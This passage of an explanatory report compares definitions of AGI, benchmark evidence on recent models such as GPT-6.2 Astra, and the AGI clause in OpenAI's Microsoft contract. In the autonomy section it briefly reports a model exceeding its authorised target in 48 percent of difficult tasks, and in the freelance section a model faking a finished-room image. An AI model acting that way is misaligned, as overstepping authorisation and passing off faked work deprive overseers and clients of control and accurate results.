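Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten domain scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak domains count for more. A system with full marks in nine domains and 10 percent in the tenth scores 91 percent with p = 1, 79 percent as p approaches 0, and 53 percent with p = −1. The exponent affects claims about how close a system has come to AGI, like Brockman's "70 to 80%" in the spring, but not which systems are AGI, because full marks in every domain give 100 percent for any p.

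Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not economic value, and note that the iPhone earns billions of dollars without being intelligent. Their standard and the Charter's can therefore disagree in both directions. A system that scored 100 points would resemble a very able graduate with no profession, and might do worse than nurses, lawyers and accountants at their jobs. A system with no long-term memory might outperform all three by rereading a huge file of notes before each task. An employer would care only whether this method worked, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want testers to mistake them for the missing ability.

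### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because with enough practice or built-in knowledge a system can become highly skilled at almost any task while barely generalising. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from those it has met. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard at chess after a thousand games while the other needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, although they play equally well.

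The latest ARC-AGI test puts a system into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The testers also compare the number of actions it takes with the number people take. The score depends on what counts as part of the system. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

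In January 2025, Altman described an earlier version of ARC Prize's test as "a North Star toward AGI" and noted that a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5 percent, above the 85 percent needed to pass. PYMNTS put "Passes AGI Threshold" in its headline. ARC Prize doesn't accept that passing the test means a system is AGI, and it warns that even a perfect score on the latest version wouldn't prove it.

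The Charter's definition doesn't specify how a system must acquire its abilities. A model that OpenAI trained on millions of examples of every common job would qualify if it outperformed people at most of them. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, would presumably be unimpressed, since he told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the whole internet.

### Jobs and a list of ten tasks

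The definition closest to the Charter's is the employment test, which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A program passes Nilsson's test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress until then. This is easier than the Charter's standard in one respect, because the program only has to do acceptable work and needn't outperform anyone. It is harder in another, because the program has to be able to do all of the jobs rather than most of them.

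In late 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks as the terms of a bet. The AGI Society reports that they regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Four of the tasks come from a shorter list Marcus published in 2022: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three more are writing biographies without inventing facts, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and mastering the basics of a new video game within hours. The last three are producing a book good enough for a Pulitzer, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel, all with little or no human help.

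Ordinary competent people could do only seven of the ten tasks, so a system needs at least one prize-worthy achievement to reach eight, and hardly any human could pass. The test also leaves out nearly everything most people do at work, so a system that passed it might be unable to do ordinary office work. Morris and colleagues made a related criticism of the 2022 list. They argued that failing some of its tasks may show that a system isn't AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

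### Superintelligence and the automated AI researcher

Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, since a system can be an AGI without outperforming the leading specialist in any field. Morris and colleagues use the word for a general system that outperforms every human, and Hendrycks and colleagues for one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

In everyday use, people often don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires AGI to outperform the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" could mean either AGI or superintelligence, depending on whether "humans" means typical people or all people.

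Agüera y Arcas thinks that generality and level of intelligence are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write a coherent sentence. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can attempt anything but isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough to count as AGI.

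In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its attention to superintelligence. The Enlightened Spectator notes that he didn't say which of the earlier definitions he meant.

OpenAI's other stated goal is an automated AI researcher, which Altman has said he wants by March 2028. Pachocki's "research intern" was a step towards it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the completed version "Recursive AI", a system that carries out all AI research and development without human input. They think it could come before or after AGI. Under the Charter definition, such a system would cover only one small occupation. AI researchers earn a tiny share of all wages, so it would fall far short of doing half of all economically valuable work. It might still matter more than a system that qualified, because it could soon design one.

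### A research agent and an office worker

Two hypothetical systems show how much the verdicts can differ. The first, a research agent, finds results in mathematics, biology and AI that leading specialists have missed, and it can learn an unfamiliar field from a few papers. But it fails at routine office work, double-booking meetings, paying invoices twice and forgetting a client's standing instructions. The second, an AI office worker, does most desk jobs better than the typical employee, day and night, without supervision. But it has never produced an original idea, and it needs thousands of worked examples to learn anything new.

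| Definition | Research agent | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | No | Only if physical work doesn't count |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Doubtful: smarter, but not generally | Doubtful: general, but not clearly smarter |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 4, though no level is AGI | Level 3 or 5, though no level is AGI |
| Altman's "AGI-like" invention | Yes | No |
| Brockman's "mission concept" | No verdict | No verdict |
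| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | No | Probably |
| Well-educated adult, 100 points | No | Probably not |
| Learning efficiency | High score, no pass mark | Low score, no pass mark |
| Employment test | No | Many jobs, but not a full pass |
| Marcus–Brundage, eight of ten | Probably not | No |
| Superintelligence | No | No |
| Automated AI researcher | Probably | No |

OpenAI's scale puts invention (Level 4) below running an organization (Level 5), but the abilities may not arrive in that order. The office worker might reach Level 5 without reaching Level 4, because many organizations, such as payroll bureaus, never invent anything. It falls short of the well-educated adult because it learns so slowly. Its lack of discoveries doesn't matter by that standard, since most well-educated adults haven't made any either. It could do six of the tasks on the Marcus–Brundage list, but not the video game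 or the three prizes.

The research agent does badly on nearly every definition of AGI in the table, but it may be the better guess at what OpenAI will have by the end of the year. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said in September that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is the kind of result the research agent would produce, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle invoices. Altman could sincerely call such a system AGI because it invents things, even though it wouldn't meet the Charter's definition.

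### Whether the term is too vague to use

Because these verdicts differ so much, some researchers would rather stop using the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that abilities will arrive at different times, so there is "no clear finish line", and that governments should watch for specific dangerous ones: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*, which came out seven months later. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think the term is a poor trigger for policy and still want it to have a definite meaning when others use it.

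Aguilera Briones argues, more pessimistically, that further evidence won't settle the matter. The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, because applying them is partly a value judgment. Intelligence seems to be at least partly such a concept. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, their critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it was general intelligence. Aguilera Briones also tested the sample claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only one of the five families of definition used in the test supported it.

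The Enlightened Spectator complains that the term "AGI" is so loose that OpenAI's claims about it can't be falsified. But dropping the term could also benefit the company. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, said in 2025 that calling AGI "not a useful term" was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while building more powerful models.

The usual defence is that vague words can have clear cases. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Similarly, a chess engine is not AGI, while a system that did every job better and more cheaply than the best human, learned new jobs faster and made discoveries would be AGI by every definition here that sets a threshold. Morris and colleagues also rely on clear cases when they let a tester rule a system out by finding ordinary tasks it can't do.

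This defence works at the extremes, but baldness depends mostly on one thing, hair, while AGI depends on several. The research agent is far ahead on originality and far behind on breadth, and we can't settle which should count by measuring more. Some philosophers call a vague statement true only if it is true under every reasonable precise definition of the vague word, and false only if it is false under all of them. By that rule, "the office worker is AGI" is neither true nor false, and an OpenAI announcement that didn't name a definition could easily be neither as well.

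## How far current systems meet the Charter definition

If OpenAI announced AGI and cited the Charter definition, evidence could partly settle whether its system met that definition. Nobody has tested an AI system on a list of tasks that represents all economically valuable work. Researchers have instead tested models on samples of office and freelance work, and have separately measured how well models operate on their own. Many of the most informative results are also for models from earlier in 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 came out that autumn.

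### GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work

GDPval comes closest to the Charter's wording. It covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. People from those occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, reports a total of 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The answers include documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets.

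Other professionals compare each answer blind with a person's work, and the headline score is the percentage of answers that win or tie. The best model in the original 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from earlier in 2026, reached 84.9 percent, according to *LLM Benchmark Watch*.

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent on GDPval covers tasks that someone has already separated from a job and described clearly. At face value the score is far more than "most", and OpenAI has since replaced the model twice. However, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. GDPval tasks come with their files attached, so they don't test whether AI can notice that a client's records are incomplete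 and get the missing ones, as an accountant has to.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of test results but none from GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, since OpenAI defines AGI by economic work. A commentator at techtrenches.dev also found no GDPval score in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), but conceded that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI. OpenAI does not appear to have published a GDPval score for Astra since.

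Artificial Analysis (2026) did test Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval. In results from 9 September, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means its work would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra also took far fewer steps, 24 per task against Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. OpenAI may have left GDPval out because Astra did slightly worse than Sol, or because it thought the test had little room left to show improvement, which would be reasonable given how often human graders disagree. Neither explanation would mean that Astra does worse than professionals, because an Elo gap between two models doesn't show how either compares with a person.

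### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers complete projects that freelancers have done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240, including work in architecture, animation, product design, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because some projects were very large.

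For each project, three evaluators review the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators say yes.

When the developers launched the index in late 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects the testers had evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have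 been 14.6 percent. Fable 5 is the newest model on the leaderboard, so the index doesn't show how Astra, Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would perform.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 percent of GDPval's tasks and on 6 percent of RLI's projects. In both tests, people judged the results against a professional's work, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work required. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing the kinds of file that language models are good at. Many RLI projects require a model to operate design software, look at what it has made and keep a set of files consistent. For one project, a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model with no surface textures and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room.

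RLI probably understates how well AI does desk work in general. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include animation and jewellery design, which few office workers do. RLI also doesn't weight its projects by what such work earns across the economy. The 15.8 percent automation rate covers only these 240 projects and isn't AI's share of all remote work.

The index's testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, 100 attempts would cost $15,000 and yield about 16 acceptable results, at roughly $950 each. That is more than the freelancers' average price, and the client would still have to find out which results were acceptable. AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

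The best evidence on the newest models comes from a single workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is an unusual employer, but its standard is close to the test that matters under the Charter definition, which is whether someone who knows the job well would accept the system's work.

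*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, if current trends continue, there may be no obvious moment when AI starts to outperform people at more than half of work. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations. It found that AI had improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

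### Tests of autonomy

A model can do excellent work and still need guidance at every step. OpenAI's launch announcement includes three tests in which Astra had to carry out computer tasks by itself, and the three scores measure different things.

AutomationBench is a set of business workflows from Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications. Astra scored 41.4 percent, up from 18.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of 31.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This is presumably the share of workflows it completed, because OpenAI marks another test as giving partial credit but not this one. However, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 69 percent and Sol 60 on its own version of the benchmark, so whether Astra completes most of the workflows depends on the version.

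On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI also lists under computer use, Astra scored 59.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in desktop software, but that test gives credit for unfinished work, so a model that got three quarters of the way through every task and finished none could score about 75. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

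Each of these scores is the model's best at any effort setting, so a cheaper setting might give worse results.

Autonomy also depends on whether a system stays within its instructions when unsupervised. In a test of difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra asks questions while continuing with other parts of a job, but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. This behaviour fits the looser reading of "highly autonomous".

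### How long a task can be

METR tries to measure how long and difficult a task can be before a model becomes unreliable, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours.

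In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the work on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

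The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that no variation in method changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. But people differ greatly in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as those differences would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

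For the Charter definition, the choice of tasks matters more than these errors. METR's standard set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with instructions clear enough that a computer can grade the answers. The people METR times are new to each project, as a recent hire would be, so an experienced employee might finish a "week-long" task much sooner. Success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

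The pattern may not hold at all outside such fields. On RLI, models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they may take only minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours.

METR's November tasks included some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as it does in a lot of the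 work managers do.

### How much the surrounding software matters

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 have little to do with paid work, but they show how much a result can depend on the software around a model. A model plays through a series of separate requests. In the standard setup from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, it carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and with it Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At the "low" effort setting, the adapter raised the score from 17.5 to 98 percent.

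Other companies can get the same effect. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores about 30 percent on its own but reached 100 percent when the chipmaker Nvidia gave it elaborate memory and tools.

The Charter defines AGI as "systems", so the higher scores are arguably the relevant ones. An employer would use an AI with whatever software made it work best. ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the adapter Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

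Software also complicates comparisons over time. In the first round of RLI, the testers allowed $30 per project. By July they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, gave the models better agent software and added a second AI that criticised drafts until the first had improved them. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is therefore partly due to better software and larger budgets. A low score also doesn't prove that a model can't do the work, because it might do better with another setup.

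### What has changed in the economy

If AI outperformed people at most valuable work and employers acted on it, national statistics would eventually show it. Suppose AI let companies do half of all work in half the time. They would need a quarter fewer hours for the same output, so output per hour would rise by a third. American output per hour typically grows by 1 to 3 percent a year, and there has been no jump close to a third. Employment and labour's share of national income are harder to interpret, because companies that become more productive sometimes hire more people, and labour's share was declining gradually long before ChatGPT.

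Changes in freelance work are easier to connect to AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' hourly rates became a better predictor of who would get the job, while their education, job history and ratings became less useful. Clients may have decided that AI had made competent work easy to find, so they could choose on price. Freelance work is also changing in other ways. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

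One could object that such figures lag behind what AI can do. The UCLA data stop five months before Astra came out. Companies also need time to connect a new system to their software, change who does what and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and the gains came later. Some benefits may never appear in GDP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

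The reply is that the Charter definition is about work, so a system that outperforms people at most work should eventually have a visible effect on it. Upwork should be one of the first places where this effect appears, because clients can switch to AI on their next project without laying anyone off. A 7 percent fall is smaller than one would expect if machines were already better and cheaper at most of what freelancers sell in those categories. But freelancers use AI too, so contracts can continue even after AI has taken over much of the work.

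The reply is fairly persuasive against the claim that models available in early 2026 met the definition by an employer's standards. It is less persuasive against the same claim about Astra, which has been out for only three months, and has no force against a claim about an internal system, which customers can't use.

### Huang, Marcus and the AGI Society

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus disagreed, citing the ten tasks he had agreed with Miles Brundage. Both men have a stake in the answer. Huang sells the chips used to train and run these models, and Marcus has bet against such claims and published his scepticism for years.

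The AGI Society, which organises research conferences on AGI, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society also found that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had tried Astra on many of the existing ones. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a program must create something that its designers can't explain. Its list also includes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee.

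Astra may do fairly well on Marcus's list. OpenAI used it to put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into a form a computer could check, which is close to one of the ten tasks, and its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it could learn the basics of a new video game. But it would still need at least one prize-worthy achievement to pass. Marcus seems to be right by his own test, though that test has little to do with ordinary paid work. Huang didn't name a test to check his claim against.

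The AGI Society also warned that an ability shown by one of OpenAI's systems isn't necessarily an ability of Astra, since an unreleased model had found the proof that Astra checked. This is a fair criticism of claims about Astra, but it matters less under the Charter definition, which lets a company count several systems together.

### Which readings the evidence supports

A rough calculation shows how far apart the answers are. If one test's result were typical of all desk work, and AI won no other work, AI's share of all work by pay would be that result multiplied by 0.46, Dingel and Neiman's figure for the share of wages earned in jobs that can be done remotely.

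| Result taken as typical | Share of desk work | Share of all work, by pay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on GDPval, 84.9% | 85% | 39% |
| Fable 5 on RLI, 15.8% | 16% | 7% |

Neither test uses a representative sample, so the figures are only illustrations. The one result above half depends on generous choices: leaving out physical work, counting tasks instead of jobs, treating a tie as a win and ignoring the cost of checking. Someone who accepts all these choices, along with the looser reading of "highly autonomous", can reasonably say that public systems have met the Charter definition since GPT-5.5. Brockman's opinion that OpenAI has reached AGI is defensible on that reading, though he didn't give it as his reason.

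Public systems don't meet the stricter readings of the definition. If physical work counts, AI falls well short of half of all work, even with GDPval's result. If a system must deliver a complete project that a client would accept, the best one measured succeeds about one time in six. Combining models wouldn't close that gap, because Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 together would have completed only 30 percent of RLI projects even if no two had succeeded at the same one. The newest models also failed to meet the standard of the one employer known to have compared them with its staff.

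Other readings remain untested. Nobody has published a trial in which an AI held an ordinary job for months, with colleagues, difficult clients and instructions that changed along the way. RLI excludes any project that involves direct contact with clients or takes a long time to evaluate. Artificial Analysis has a test that simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than another model on it, but this doesn't show whether a good employee would have done better. Tests of physical work are at an even earlier stage. In November, Artificial Analysis released a first version of a test with ten tasks in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot.

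## What an AGI declaration did under the Microsoft contract, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI put the word AGI into a contract because it needed money for a great deal of computing power and didn't want to sell AGI, its main goal, to get it. When it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to pay for its research but would have changed the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

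OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, which would be hard if one investor already had the right to sell it. Microsoft's licence therefore let it build products on OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the contract's AGI clause several times before apparently dropping it in April 2026. The 2019 contract is now public, but for later versions outsiders have to rely mostly on the companies' short summaries, court filings and press reports, which don't always agree.

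### 2019: a licence that stopped short of AGI

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, from The Verge. This is the Charter definition, except that the Charter has "systems" instead of "a system". The singular might have ruled out a group of specialised models, unless another clause made singular terms include the plural, as many contracts do.

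In the announcement, Brockman wrote that an AGI would master fields of study "to the world-expert level", and more of them than any one human. That description would have made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, but the contract used the Charter's definition.

OpenAI's nonprofit board decided whether a system met the definition. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's web page about its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". The current version, *Our structure*, no longer includes that sentence.

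Accounts differ on what would have followed an AGI declaration. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's old page excluded only the AGI system itself from the licences and other commercial terms. This narrower account fits better with a licence for "pre-AGI technologies", and it implies that Microsoft would have kept the older models. Keeping them might not have helped Microsoft much, since customers would soon have wanted the new system.

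Court papers that are now public help explain why Microsoft accepted such a clause. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of them, found a July 2019 email in which Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the real money would come from selling computing to OpenAI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The company's leaders also had little reason to think AGI was close. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had written in early 2018 that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". If Microsoft's leaders still thought AGI was far off a year later, they would have expected to give up little by accepting the clause.

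The AGI clause looked riskier for Microsoft in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft learned of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before he did. The same board had the power to decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no seat on it. Over the following days, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and his colleagues vetted candidates for a new board by text message. This gave Microsoft some influence over who would make the AGI decision, but the influence was informal and depended on Altman wanting their advice.

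### 2023: a test based on profit

By then the companies also had a profit test for AGI. Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion. In December 2024, The Information reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under the companies' 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the agreement itself was not public.

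The figure makes more sense alongside the way OpenAI paid investors at the time. It capped their returns, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a third-party digest of the court filings, lists Microsoft's caps for each round:

| Year | Invested | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
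| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion |

These add up to $92 billion, the figure that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from Microsoft planning documents disclosed at the trial. The other early investors were presumably owed the rest of the $100 billion. OpenAI's employees had a separate vehicle with a target of $150 billion, so the test can't have covered everyone with a capped share.

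The profit test is quite sensible as a commercial term, though absurd as a definition of intelligence. Under it, OpenAI couldn't take AGI away from Microsoft until it had something that could repay Microsoft in full. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded from the test that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. Earlier commentators had assumed that Microsoft carried most of the risk in the partnership.

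The threshold for AGI may also have been rising. According to Ithildin, the $60 billion cap was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would add $12 billion in the first year. If the test was tied to what investors were owed rather than to a fixed sum, it became harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Many summaries of the test left out the word "ability". OpenAI needed only to have systems that could earn $100 billion, not to have earned it already. An internal system with no customers could therefore have qualified, if someone had been able to show what it would earn.

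Judging by its reported finances, OpenAI is far from $100 billion in profit. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

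Those losses don't show how much its systems can earn, though, because part of the spending goes to developing the next ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system brings in $50 billion a year and costs $30 billion a year to run. Its profit is $20 billion a year and would total $100 billion after five years. But if a rival's better model takes its customers after one year, its total profit is only $20 billion. The reported wording doesn't specify a period or what to assume about competitors. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on everything a system could do and still disagreed about whether it was AGI, because they expected different prices in 2029.

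It's also unclear whether the companies replaced the 2019 definition with the profit test or added the test to it. The phrase "only when" in The Information's report suggests that OpenAI had to meet the profit test, perhaps along with other conditions.

### The paper OpenAI didn't publish

While the definition still had this force, OpenAI's researchers wrote "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a paper that set out a scale for classifying progress in AI. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Wired's report that the paper seemed nearly final by late 2024. OpenAI had hired a copy editor and was preparing images for a blog post to announce the paper, but OpenAI didn't publish it. Several people told Wired that staff had cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold it back, because specific claims about future capabilities could complicate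 a later declaration of AGI.

The worry was probably that a published scale would limit the board's broad discretion to decide whether a system outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work." Microsoft's lawyers could have asked where the system stood on OpenAI's own scale, and a low rating would have weakened the declaration. A vague definition was more useful to OpenAI as long as it might want to use the clause or threaten to use it.

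Wired's sources were anonymous and described the partnership as one reason among others, so the contract may not have been decisive. OpenAI also does not seem to have published the paper since April 2026, when that reason disappeared. The research may have been out of date by then, or the company may still see some benefit in not committing itself.

### October 2025: a panel and a longer licence

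In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, but GeekWire reports that Microsoft's original investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, including changes of structure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, another Verge article, adds that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion of funding if it missed a year-end deadline. Microsoft also had a reason to reopen the contract, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely, according to Fortune (2025).

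On 28 October the companies announced a new agreement. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it. The summary that OpenAI (2025) published ties several of Microsoft's rights to the outcome:

| Term | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Ended | Continued |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Ended | Lasted through 2030 |
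| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Lasted through 2032, post-AGI models included | Lasted through 2032 |

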